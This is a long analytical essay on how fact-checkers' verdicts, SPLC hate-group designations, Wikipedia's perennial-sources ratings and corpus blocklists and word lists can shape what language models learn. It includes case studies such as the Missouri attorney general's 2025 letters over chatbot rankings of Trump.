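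Her complaint about the examples seems fair, but consistency among checkers shows only that their verdicts aren't arbitrary. They could still share a mistaken idea of which questions have factual answers, just as news raters could share a bias. The objection about causes still applies to the senator's tax cut, but it hardly applies to checking whether a quotation is genuine.

### How often fact-checkers agree

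*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Post*'s Fact Checker. According to *Matching claims appendix for "'Fact checking' fact checkers"* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), Lim collected 1,178 PolitiFact checks and 325 *Post* checks of statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election. Wikipedia's article *Fact checking* reports that only 77 statements appeared in both sets. The two checkers gave the same rating to 49 of these (64%) and close ratings to another 22, so they agreed on 92% if close ratings count as agreement.

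Lim reported an overlap of about one in ten, which is roughly the share when both checks in each of the 77 pairs are counted (154 of 1,503). The paired checks make up nearly a quarter of the *Post*'s total but under 7% of PolitiFact's.

In an earlier draft, Lim concluded that there was "little agreement" in the ratings. Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), a blog post that reproduced the abstract, gives her figure as a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

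kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two checkers agree on 64% of claims and chance alone would make them agree on 25%, kappa is 0.39/0.75, or 0.52. According to the draft, that is well below what social scientists accept when two people classify the same material. The published version was more favorable, reporting that the checkers did fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths but worse on claims in the ambiguous middle of the scale.

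Lee and colleagues compared Snopes with PolitiFact on a much larger scale, using software to match claims in 22,349 articles published between January 2016 and August 2022. Of Snopes's 11,639 claims, 749 had a match at PolitiFact, and 521 of those (69.6%) had the same rating. The researchers then read the other 228 pairs to find out why the ratings differed.

| Reason for the difference | Pairs |
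|---|---|
| Snopes uses finer categories, such as "Miscaptioned" | 98 |
| The checkers focused on different aspects | 59 |
| The claims were similar but differed in a key detail | 57 |
| One checker called the claim unproven and the other called it false | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

The one contradiction was about Ben Carson, later a member of Trump's cabinet, who wrote in 2014 that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should lose citizenship and face deportation. Snopes and PolitiFact disagreed about whether he had said this of illegal immigrants, because Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and PolitiFact took it to include any American.

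One study seems to find poor agreement and the other almost perfect agreement, but their raw figures, 64% and 70%, are close. The conclusions differ mainly because Lim used kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, whereas Lee and colleagues set aside disagreements they could explain. Lim also studied candidates, who often speak ambiguously, while Snopes covers many viral rumours that are simply false. Matching affected the results too, because two people judged Lim's pairs by hand, but Lee and colleagues used software that compared wording and so paired "five people died" in the Capitol riot with "only one person died". Without the 57 pairs of that kind, the rate of identical ratings rises from 70% to 75% (521 of 692).

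Markowitz, Levine and colleagues also separated the choice of statements from the rating scale when they compared the *Post* and PolitiFact on Donald Trump's claims as president (*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, 2023).

The figure of one contradiction is probably the more useful one for someone who reads the articles. Snopes rated as False a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay raise. PolitiFact rated it Mostly False, because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up although their salaries had not. The two checkers agreed on all the facts. But a developer who trains a model only on labels discards the explanation, and the model gets two different labels for nearly the same claim. *Are Fact-Checking Tools Reliable?* (2024), an evaluation of Google's search tool for fact-checks, warns that human readers may also draw confused conclusions when one source rates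 a claim "Misleading" and another "Mostly True".

Neither study provides much evidence about the more than 90% of PolitiFact's claims that the other fact-checker did not check. A dataset may contain only one verdict on each of these claims, with no other to compare it with.

### From articles to training data

Many fact-checkers add a tag called ClaimReview to the code of their pages. It records in a standard form the claim, who made it, who checked it, the date and the rating. Glenn Kessler of the *Post* suggested that Google mark fact-checks in its search results. The Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research centre, then developed the tag with Google and Schema.org, which sets standards for labelling web pages. The Lab described easier automated fact-checking as an unintended consequence of the tag. In 2025 Google announced that it would stop showing the tags in ordinary search results,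 but publishers can still use them and anyone can still collect them.

LIAR, a dataset that the computer scientist William Yang Wang released in 2017, comes entirely from PolitiFact. It contains 12,836 short statements, each with one of six labels, along with the speaker's name, job and party and a count of the speaker's past ratings. That count is almost a numerical source prior, since a model can use it to estimate how far to trust a speaker before processing the statement. The count even includes the rating of the statement itself, which partly reveals the label.

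Wang's best system chose the right label about 27% of the time, compared with 21% for always guessing the most common one. The small improvement is unsurprising because the dataset leaves out the evidence PolitiFact used. A system given only the words and the speaker can learn which phrases and people tend to get bad ratings, but not how to check a claim.

LIAR, a dataset released in 2017, also still uses the label "barely-true", which PolitiFact renamed "Mostly False" in 2011. The wording makes no difference to an ordinary classifier, which treats labels as arbitrary codes, but a language model processes them as words and would learn something rather different from "barely true" than from "mostly false".

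Later datasets keep more of the fact-checkers' reasoning. AVeriTeC, which Michael Schlichtkrull, Zhijiang Guo and Andreas Vlachos released in 2023, has 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, each with the questions and answers that led to its verdict. Researchers use it to test systems that look for evidence online. Fact-checks are also used for evaluation in Full Fact's tests of chatbots and NewsGuard's catalogue of false claims. An evaluation doesn't change a model's weights, but a developer who keeps adjusting a model until it scores well can build the verdicts into it.

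Much less is known about how fact-checks are used in training. News stories often quote them, so the pretraining data of a model trained on a broad sample of the web very probably includes some. No leading developer appears to have said whether it uses LIAR, ClaimReview tags or anything similar as labels in post-training, or how much weight it gives to fact-checkers' pages.

### "Very fine people"

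In August 2017 white nationalists held a rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, against the removal of a statue of the Confederate general Robert E. Lee. One of them drove a car into a crowd of counter-protesters and killed a woman. At a press conference three days later, Trump said there were "very fine people, on both sides". In the same exchange he said he did not mean the neo-Nazis and white nationalists, who "should be condemned totally".

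People have since argued about two separate claims. One is that Trump called neo-Nazis "very fine people", which the transcript contradicts. The other is that he excused a white-supremacist rally by suggesting that decent people had joined it. Whether that is true depends on who was there and how one reads his remarks as a whole.

PolitiFact published the transcript in 2019 without rating anything. In June 2024 Snopes rated the claim about neo-Nazis False. Some readers complained that Snopes had endorsed Trump's account of the rally, so it added a note explaining that it had checked only what he said. According to the note, nearly every source that covered the rally concluded that white supremacists had planned, led and attended it, and that his description was therefore wrong.

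Training data that ended in 2023 would include years of articles that shortened the episode to "very fine people," but not the Snopes ruling. Adding the ruling would help, but it would be one page, plus any coverage of it, among a great many older ones. If a dataset copied only the label, a model could learn to connect "very fine people" with "False." It might then tell users that Trump never said the words or that his account of the rally was right, although Snopes made neither finding.

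Fact-checkers' labels can go out of date within days. On April 9, 2021, according to Lee and colleagues, Snopes rated as Unproven a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine shortly before his heart attack. Three days later PolitiFact rated it False, so anyone who had copied the Snopes label in between would have had to check the claim again.

### The Missouri letters

The Charlottesville remark came up again in June 2025, when researchers at MRC Free Speech America, part of the conservative Media Research Center, asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents by their records on antisemitism. Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta AI ranked Trump last. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek ranked him first. Microsoft's Copilot declined to answer. MRC Free Speech America (2025) complained that four of the chatbots brought up a "hoax" that even Snopes and PolitiFact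 had debunked.

The quoted answers don't quite support this. Gemini cited statements "perceived as downplaying white supremacist antisemitism" and gave the remark as an example, while ChatGPT wrote that Trump had "downplayed or equivocated". Neither wrote that he had called neo-Nazis fine people, the claim Snopes had ruled on. Grok added that Trump later condemned neo-Nazis, and DeepSeek mentioned the controversy but credited him with a hard line against extremists.

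The chatbots' training cut-offs don't explain the pattern either. ChatGPT's stated cut-off was October 2023, before the Snopes ruling, and Gemini's was January 2025, well after it, yet answers from both used the episode against Trump. Stated cut-offs are often wrong, though, and both chatbots could also search the web.

On July 9, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent letters about the rankings to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) noted that social media companies had relied on outside fact-checkers, and he called the chatbots "Factcheck 2.0". He invoked a state law against deceptive business practices, on the theory that the companies promised consumers neutral facts but delivered something else. He also suggested that they might lose their federal immunity, apparently meaning Section 230.

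Bailey asked Microsoft whether it had ever designed its algorithms to disfavour people for their politics, including by selecting "facts" for reasons other than accuracy, and whether it had reason to believe they did so in practice. He demanded all documents about suppressing or demoting any input "to produce a deliberately curated response", as well as the records on training data, weighting and design that would explain Trump's low ranking. He asked the company to comply voluntarily and told it to get in touch if it needed more than 30 days.

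The letter accused Copilot of ranking Trump last, although the test it relied on had reported that Copilot refused. The Verge's *A Republican state attorney general is formally investigating…* pointed out that Bailey's office could have spotted the mistake, because all four letters said that only three chatbots had put Trump last. The Missouri Attorney General's Office's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, similarly accuses four chatbots of misleading answers but names only three that ranked him last.

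The larger mistake was to treat the ranking as a factual question. Bailey cited the move of the US embassy to Jerusalem, the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, and Trump's Jewish relatives. When the Jewish Telegraphic Agency asked ChatGPT the question, it cited Trump's dinner with the antisemite Nick Fuentes, his use of the slur "shylock" and his accusation that Jews who vote for Democrats are disloyal, according to The Forward's *After AI chatbots rank Trump low on antisemitism, Missouri's top lawyer threatens tech companies*. Someone who accepts every item on both lists could still rank Trump first or last, depending on how much weight they give to support for Israel. Brown (2025), in *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump*, made much the same point and noted that the press release accused chatbots of "radical rhetoric" about America's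 founding without giving an example.

Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* asked two First Amendment scholars about the letters. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago said Bailey could not threaten a consumer-protection case to change how private companies' products rank the president. Evelyn Douek of Stanford called the fraud theory ridiculous, but warned that companies may prefer to appease officials even when the law is on their side. Asking the questions is easier to justify than threatening the companies over the answers. A company that advertised neutrality while secretly tilting its chatbot might well be deceiving its customers, but a low ranking for one politician is very weak evidence of that.

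The inquiry seems to have led to no further action. *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*, by FIRE, the free-speech group that represents NewsGuard, reports that no lawsuit followed, and Bailey has since left office. *Missouri Attorney General requested information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Meta*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation, lists no step after the letters.

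Nothing made public traced the rankings to an outside rater. Bailey's letter to Microsoft names no fact-checker, rating or dataset that might have produced them. The best-known fact-check on the Charlottesville remark favours Trump, which fits poorly with the "Factcheck 2.0" theory, because a chatbot that had inherited it should have treated him a little more favourably. The events that ChatGPT cited had all received wide news coverage, which is enough to explain why it had information about them.

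Meta AI's answer referred to "the provided search results", so at least some of it came from retrieval. It marked Trump down for "overreach", citing a comment by the credit-rating agency S&P Global on his threats to Harvard's tax status. S&P is an outside rater, but it was concerned with Harvard's ability to repay its debts. MRC Free Speech America also relied on an outside rater, using the Anti-Defamation League's counts of antisemitic incidents to criticise the high rankings for Joe Biden. Wikipedia's editors have ruled the League, a Jewish civil-rights group, unreliable on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

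Bailey's last two demands were well suited to finding verdicts that a chatbot had inherited from third parties, because they would have covered any site list, ratings licence or instructions to graders. If the companies handed over any such material, neither they nor Missouri appears to have published it.

### Hate-group designations

The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC)'s label for Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF) is more open to dispute than most fact-checks. ADF calls itself a Christian law firm that protects religious freedom, while the SPLC lists it as an anti-LGBTQ hate group. There doesn't seem to be a well-documented case of a chatbot repeating this or any other SPLC designation as fact. It could easily happen, though, because writers can shorten "which the SPLC lists as a hate group" to "a hate group", and a model trained on enough such sentences may do the same.

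ADF rejects the label. *Testimony Before the House Committee on Judiciary* (Bangert, 2026), delivered in June, presents ADF as a mainstream organisation that has won 18 Supreme Court cases since 2011 and works with lawmakers from both parties. These facts don't refute the SPLC, because its definition concerns whether a group maligns a class of people, and a group can do that and still win cases. But they do make "hate group" a poor summary for a reader who hears nothing else about ADF.

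In its defence, the SPLC says it does not list groups merely for opposing same-sex marriage or believing that homosexuality is a sin. It called the belief that it does a "major misconception", according to *SPLC Finally Clears Up 'Major Misconception' About Whether It Is 'Anti-Christian'*, an article in The Daily Signal, a conservative site hostile to the SPLC. When PolitiFact reviewed the SPLC's evidence against ADF, it found anti-LGBTQ rhetoric spread over 23 years, with many examples more than a decade old. Whether old statements should still count depends partly on whether the group has disowned them, and a two-word label includes neither the dates of the statements nor any later disavowal.

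A developer could also pick up such labels from its advisers. The Daily Signal quotes a critic who objects that Anthropic partnered with the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism, which former SPLC leaders founded. Such a partnership could shape a model's training, but it is not evidence that any designation got into a model.

The SPLC's own standing has come into question. Techdirt's *White Supremacists Spin DOJ's SPLC Indictment To Legitimize Extremism & Expand Recruitment* (2026) reports that a federal grand jury indicted the SPLC in April 2026 for wire fraud, bank fraud and conspiracy to commit money laundering. Prosecutors allege that it paid more than $3 million in donated funds to informants linked to violent extremist groups without telling donors. The SPLC denies the charges and has asked the court to dismiss them as vindictive.

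The charges concern money and donors, so even a conviction wouldn't show that the SPLC was wrong about ADF. Some readers will still want to take the charges into account, which they can do only if a chatbot attributes the label to the SPLC instead of simply calling ADF a hate group.

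## Wikipedia's list of reliable and unreliable sources

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have also rated the SPLC, and they consider it generally reliable. The rating appears on a page called "perennial sources", where editors summarise their past arguments about hundreds of newspapers, websites and organisations. Unlike NewsGuard and the fact-checkers, who depend on other people to act on their verdicts, Wikipedia's editors act on their own by deciding what the encyclopedia may cite. AI developers then train models on the encyclopedia.

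### How editors rate a source

Editors of the English-language Wikipedia started the list in 2018. It has five main categories, and a source can fall into more than one.

| Category | How editors treat the source | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | They accept it for most facts | *New York Times*, *Wall Street Journal*, Al Jazeera, SPLC |
| Marginally reliable | They decide case by case | China Daily, *National Review*, Salon |
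| Generally unreliable | They normally avoid it, and never use it for claims about living people | Daily Wire, The Federalist, Daily Kos |
| Deprecated | They prohibit it in general, except for uncontroversial statements about itself | *Daily Mail*, Newsmax, Occupy Democrats, China Global Television Network |
| Blacklisted | The software blocks links to it, usually because people have abused them | Breitbart News, Natural News, The Points Guy |

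These categories only partly match NewsGuard's scores. Both raters put China Daily above Newsmax. But NewsGuard scores the Daily Wire slightly above China Daily, while Wikipedia's editors put the Daily Wire a category below. NewsGuard also gives China Daily and China Global Television Network the same score, though the editors have deprecated the latter. A model that learned one set of ratings would therefore treat somewhat different sources as reliable than a model that learned the other.

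Editors who disagree about whether an article may cite a source usually start by discussing it on the Reliable Sources Noticeboard, a public forum. If the source is contentious, someone may open a request for comment, a formal discussion that any editor can join. An editor who took no part in the discussion then weighs the quality of the arguments as well as the number of editors on each side, closes the discussion, and writes a summary. According to the guide *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/Instructions*, any editor may add the result to the list, though this takes some skill with Wikipedia's table markup.

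Editors describe the list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, as a summary of repeated discussions in which "context matters tremendously". If nobody has argued about a source, it has no rating. Some editors think the list has grown beyond this purpose. On its talk page, they complained that it includes sources nobody has discussed for five or ten years, and others that only a few people ever discussed.

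Anyone can reopen a rating by starting a new discussion. In 2019 editors deprecated a batch of sources that they associated with Russian disinformation in Ukraine, including the television channel 112 Ukraine. An editor later noticed that nobody had discussed the channel individually, according to its entry in Wikipedia's perennial sources list. A second discussion, in 2020, ended with the milder rating "generally unreliable".

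Ratings can also get worse. Editors considered Fox News generally reliable in 2010, advised caution about its political and scientific coverage in 2020, and by June 2024 rated it generally unreliable on those subjects. CNET, a technology site, has separate ratings for three periods, because editors trusted its older articles but not those published after it started using AI to write articles. A developer who copied one label per site would lose the distinction between periods.

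### How a rating reaches a model

Suppose that only the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, reports that a minister took an undeclared holiday with a lobbyist. An editor tries to add this to the minister's Wikipedia article, and the software warns that the source is deprecated. If the editor adds it anyway, someone else will probably remove the citation. If the *Guardian* confirms the story, the sentence can return with the *Guardian* as its source. Otherwise it stays out. A developer then trains a model on the article, which never mentions that editors distrust the *Mail*. The model either learns about the holiday with no sign that the *Mail* broke the story, or doesn't learn about it from Wikipedia at all.

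The first step is well documented. Aitolkyn Baigutanova and colleagues found in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (2023) that the median lifespan of a citation fell by more than two-thirds after editors deprecated or blacklisted its source. The later steps are an inference, since nobody seems to have trained two models on Wikipedia, one with the removed material and one without, to measure the difference.

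This route probably affects what a model learns about the minister more than what it learns about the *Mail*. Developers often remove links and formatting before training, as Meta did for its first Llama model, so the training text may include the sentence but not the footnote naming its source. The source rating would then influence whether the model treats the claim as true, without teaching it to prefer the *Guardian*.

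Persian Wikipedia relies heavily on Iranian state media, including some outlets that English Wikipedia's editors have deprecated. A model trained on both editions learns from articles that reflect conflicting judgments about the same outlets.

### How much Wikipedia weighs

Wikipedia made up 3 billion of the roughly 499 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) in the corpus for GPT-3, or 0.6%, according to OpenAI's 2020 paper on the model. But OpenAI drew 3% of the training text from Wikipedia, so GPT-3 was trained on Wikipedia more than three times over but on less than half of the main web crawl. Wikipedia supplied 4.5% of the training text for Meta's first Llama model in 2023.

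These figures are old, and training corpora have since grown much faster than Wikipedia. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. If English Wikipedia has around 5 billion tokens, one pass through it would supply 0.03% of that total. Developers can still repeat Wikipedia during training, and other websites copy and paraphrase it. Some developers also use it as an example of good writing when they filter the rest of the web.

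AI developers still want Wikipedia's text. The researcher Ryan McGrady wrote in Techdirt in July 2026 that developers rely heavily on Wikipedia and give clean, reasonably reliable sources more weight in training. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, now charges companies such as Google and Meta for using its articles and slows down some automated copying, according to The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026).

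Chatbots also fetch Wikipedia articles while answering. Profound, a marketing-analytics firm, found that Wikipedia was the site ChatGPT cited most between August 2024 and June 2025, with 7.8% of all citations. Semrush, another marketing-analytics firm, measured a steep fall in ChatGPT's citations of Wikipedia in September 2025, so these shares can change within weeks. Retrieval brings in the current version of an article, which reflects the sources editors accept at the time.

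### The Daily Mail, 2017

In February 2017, Wikipedia editors prohibited most uses of the *Daily Mail*, which became the first deprecated source. Supporters cited its "reputation for poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication". Opponents replied that it was reliable on some subjects and may have been more reliable in the past. The *Mail* strongly objected. An editorial in *The Times* suggested that the editors disliked the *Mail*'s opinions more than its errors. Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales defended the editors and said the *Mail* ran stories that "simply aren't true".

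The opponents had a point that a blanket rule is imprecise, since a paper can invent celebrity gossip and still report football scores correctly. But the rule is easier to apply. Instead of arguing about each article, volunteers can remove the citation and look for a better one, which takes a few seconds for a football score. Wikipedia mainly loses stories that no other outlet has covered, and editors can't tell which of those are true without doing the reporting themselves.

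Editors reaffirmed the Daily Mail decision in 2018 and later copied it for other sources. In Wikipedia's perennial sources list, the entry for the left-wing site Occupy Democrats describes a deprecation "à la the Daily Mail". Editors may still cite the site for its own opinions, but not for facts.

### The Anti-Defamation League, 2024

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) counts antisemitic incidents and keeps a database of hate symbols. In April 2024, Wikipedia editors began discussing whether to trust the ADL on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, antisemitism and hate symbols. About 120 editors took part over two months. The discussion ran to more than 650 comments and nearly 67,000 words, according to *Did Wikipedia "ban" the Anti-Defamation League?*, a post on The Wikipedian, a blog about Wikipedia.

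The ADL's critics said it had changed its method so that some pro-Palestinian protests counted as antisemitic incidents. They also thought its definition of antisemitism was too broad, and objected to public statements by its chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, which its own staff had criticised. Other editors defended the ADL as a source in every context. In June the editors who closed the discussion rated it generally unreliable on the conflict, including on whether pro-Palestinian activists are antisemitic. They accepted it as a source on antisemitism unconnected with Israel or Zionism, and accepted the database for simple facts about a symbol but not for the symbol's history.

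Many people understood this as a ban. Jewish Journal's *Forty-three Jewish Orgs Call on Wikimedia to Reconsider Editors’ Decision on ADL* (2024) reported that Jewish organisations had asked the Wikimedia Foundation's board for "administrative reconsideration". The Wikimedia Foundation (2024) replied that the ADL remained generally reliable on topics other than the conflict. The Times of Israel's *Wikipedia rebuffs Jewish groups’ call to override editors’ move against ADL* reported that the foundation also refused to overrule the editors.

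Jewish Insider's *Inside the war over Israel at Wikipedia* (2024) questioned whether editors rated sources consistently. They still rated Amnesty International and the SPLC, both advocacy groups, as reliable. That year they had also reaffirmed Al Jazeera's rating despite complaints about its ties to the Qatari government and its coverage of Gaza. Advocacy alone therefore can't explain the ADL's rating. The editors' stated reason was that the ADL had published false claims about the conflict without retracting them, a factual charge that readers can check in the archived discussion.

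The dispute over protests, by contrast, is about how to define an antisemitic incident. If the ADL counts a rally as one and another group doesn't, they may still agree about everything that happened there. An article that leaves out the ADL's figure implicitly adopts the narrower definition. Citing the figure with the ADL's name and definition would be more informative, but a rating of "generally unreliable" discourages editors from doing that. A model trained on the article would learn only the remaining numbers.

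The ADL has since published a report on Wikipedia, *Editing for Hate* (March 2025), which accused a group of editors of anti-Israel and anti-Jewish bias. That spring, 23 members of Congress from both parties signed a letter to the Foundation, according to Walker (2025), in *US Lawmakers Pen Letter to Wikimedia Foundation Expressing ‘Concern’ Over Anti-Israel Bias*. In the letter, published by Wasserman Schultz's office, they noted that Wikipedia's elected Arbitration Committee had banned eight editors from articles about the conflict, and that five of them were among the 30 the ADL had named. This suggests that the ADL was right about the conduct of some editors, but it doesn't settle whether the ruling on the ADL was wrong, since many other people took part in that discussion.

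### Whether Wikipedia's sources lean left

Puyu Yang and Giovanni Colavizza examined nearly 30 million citations in English Wikipedia for *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (2024), and almost a third were to news media. They estimated each outlet's leaning from the politics of its audience and found a "moderate yet systematic" tilt towards liberal outlets. The tilt remained when they took the outlets' factual reliability into account.

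That counts against the simplest defence of the editors, that they cite liberal outlets more only because those outlets are more accurate. But large newsrooms publish more worth citing, and many have liberal audiences. The reliability ratings could also share the editors' biases. The citations date from 2020, when the list was two years old, so the study is better evidence of editors' general habits than of the list's effect.

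Baigutanova and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of references came from sources they classed as risky. They took that classification from the perennial sources list, so the figure is evidence that editors enforce their own ratings, but not that the ratings are right.

David Rozado looked at wording instead, in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (2024), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. He found that Wikipedia tends to associate right-leaning public figures and terms with more negative sentiment than left-leaning ones, and that OpenAI's language models share some of these associations. Wikipedia may have influenced the models, or both may have picked up the associations from news coverage.

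Anyone who studies this has to decide what neutral coverage would look like. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) offers outside researchers guidance on studying the "neutral point of view" policy, because Wikipedia's existing guides are for editors. A University of Technology Sydney article, *Wikipedia is built on a “neutral point of view”* (2025), criticises the Wikimedia Foundation for getting involved in research about its own platform.

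### The dispute in Congress and the ban on Larry Sanger

In October 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation about the list and its possible influence on AI. In the letter, reproduced in the committee's *Chairman Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Left-Wing Ideological Bias on Wikipedia*, he said that every major language model had trained on Wikipedia, and complained that editors trusted MSNBC and the SPLC but not Fox News's political coverage or the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Olohan (2025), in *Wikipedia Co-Founder Jimmy Wales Defends Blacklist Previously Exposed by MRC*, said the list was in effect a blacklist of right-leaning outlets.

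The comparison between Fox and MSNBC is the strongest of these examples, because NewsGuard ranks the two in the opposite order from Wikipedia's editors. Part of the difference is scope, since NewsGuard scores a whole site and the editors' rating of Fox covers only politics and science. Even so, the editors can't claim that every careful rater would agree with them.

Heritage is a weaker example. Editors deprecated and blacklisted it, but blacklisting is mainly a defence against harmful links. *The Forward* had reported in January 2025 that Heritage planned to "identify and target" Wikipedia editors. Defenders of the list also point out that it rejects left-wing sites such as Daily Kos and Occupy Democrats while accepting the *Wall Street Journal* and Britain's conservative *Daily Telegraph*.

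The House Oversight Committee's *Comer and Mace Investigate Efforts to Manipulate Information on Wikipedia* describes a separate Republican inquiry into organised manipulation, including pro-Kremlin efforts to reach chatbots through Wikipedia. The committee's letter that August cites the ADL's report (House Oversight Committee, 2025). Source ratings are one of the editors' defences against such campaigns, so Congress would face a trade-off if it wanted both less manipulation and looser sourcing rules.

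Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, wants to abolish the ratings. He told Congress in *On the cybersecurity subcommittee’s Wikipedia investigation* that source blacklists are evidence that the Foundation acts as a publisher, which would weaken its legal protection for what users write. His argument is weakened by the fact that volunteers make the ratings and the Foundation has declined to change them, as it did in the ADL case.

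Sanger also proposed a group called WikiProject Intellectual Diversity to bring more viewpoints to the site. While editors were debating it in June 2026, he told his 91,000 followers on X about the debate and linked to it, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’*. Editors banned him on June 22. *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, quotes the administrator who closed the discussion, who found general agreement that Sanger had recruited outsiders and was not there to build the encyclopedia, and wide concern that he had called for people to expose editors' identities.

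Sanger called the process a "kangaroo court", and some editors thought a short block would have been enough. An editor replied in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* that it was not an offence to propose the group and that the rule against canvassing protects open discussion. The ban removed the ratings' best-known critic from the discussions that set them, but it is not evidence that the ratings are biased.

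Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, so Cruz will lose the chairmanship. Bardella (2026) writes in *THE REPORT* that Robert Garcia will take over House Oversight. The Republican inquiries may well end, but some Democrats also support the complaint about anti-Israel bias. The Foundation is working on common neutrality rules for all language editions, and The Signpost (2026) reported in June that editors were commenting on a proposed global standard.

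### Contesting a rating

A publisher with a bad rating can read the whole argument behind it, which is more than most raters offer, and can respond in public and ask for a new discussion. But it can't appeal to the Foundation, it may not know who the editors are, and it must not recruit its readers to support it. It also has to persuade Wikipedia's current editors. The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson found in 2023 that many editors more sympathetic to fringe and conservative views had left as Wikipedia took firmer positions on disputed subjects.

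If a challenge succeeded and editors restored the ADL's rating, the list would change immediately, but someone would still have to put back each figure that others had removed from articles. A model trained on a 2025 copy of Wikipedia would not change. Its developer could train a new model on newer text, but other websites still have old copies of the list, and nothing in the articles that still lack the ADL's figures would show that they were missing.

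## Word lists, site lists and quality classifiers that filter training text

People who build training corpora remove web pages by the billion, often using lists and scoring tools made for other purposes. Every one of these tools reflects judgments about which text is worth keeping, and a few include outside raters' judgments about particular sites.

### From crawl to corpus

Most open corpora start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that dates to 2007. For its OLMo 3 models, the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its training data, began with 252.6 billion documents from the archive. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), simple rules cut that to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion.

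Developers usually start with the checks that need the least computing. Software applies the site blocklist before processing any text, then discards pages that are in the wrong language, very short, repetitive or full of symbols. The word blocklist and the quality classifier come next. Developers drop the classifier's low-scoring pages and may repeat high-scoring ones during training. Some also use a toxicity score, which estimates how likely readers are to find a text rude or abusive. Not every corpus goes through all of these filters.

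If a developer blocks an imaginary news site, the *Harbor Ledger*, because it is on a list of fake news sites, someone who searches the finished corpus can discover that the site is missing, but not why. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, blocked pornography sites from their corpus. They also blocked Wikipedia and the code-sharing site GitHub, partly so that others could add separate copies of them, but the finished text doesn't show that these sites were blocked for a different reason.

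To see what a filter removed, an outsider has to compare the corpus with the original crawl or rely on the developer's documentation. The developers of Salamandra, a family of multilingual models, released their filtering software but did not keep the raw data, according to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), so an outsider would have to collect the data again to make the comparison.

### Site blocklists

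RefinedWeb's blocklist, known as UT1, came from the University of Toulouse and covered about 4.6 million sites. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes UT1 as a collection of themed lists that schools often use to control internet access. People and automated tools add to it, and Fabrice Prigent updates it two or three times a week.

Nearly all the sites that RefinedWeb took from UT1 were pornographic, and most of the rest were for phishing or malware. The team also used UT1's "agressif" theme, which covers hate and racism. It contained only 390 sites, fewer than one in ten thousand of the total, but including a site in it is an outside rater's judgment, much like an SPLC designation. The team called its filtering "neutral", meaning that it avoided machine-learned judgments of content, but it still relied on Toulouse's judgment of those 390 sites.

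Penedo and colleagues checked the list for mistakes. They ran it on 832 million pages, of which 6.04 million matched, and inspected every site with more than 4,000 matches. They unblocked the popular blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites they found. There were fewer than 100 of these sites, but they accounted for a significant part of what the list would have removed. This check works well for large sites, but a small local paper that Toulouse had listed by mistake would never have reached 4,000 matches, so nobody would have looked at it.

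In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) reused part of RefinedWeb's set-up, including its use of a site blocklist to remove adult content. Anyone can train on their 15-trillion-token corpus, FineWeb, for free, so other developers can adopt the blocklist's judgments without reading it.

### The bad-words list

Google researchers built the C4 corpus from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. They removed every page that contained even one word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where including a harmless word removes one suggestion rather than whole pages of text.

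In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues published versions of C4 with and without this step. The list removed about 8% of the documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of the tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion), so the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed. A longer page has more chances to contain a listed word, whatever its subject.

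Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 documents that the word list had removed into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations were especially likely to be removed. The researchers read a sample of these pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Most of the pages they read were the kind the list was meant to remove, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

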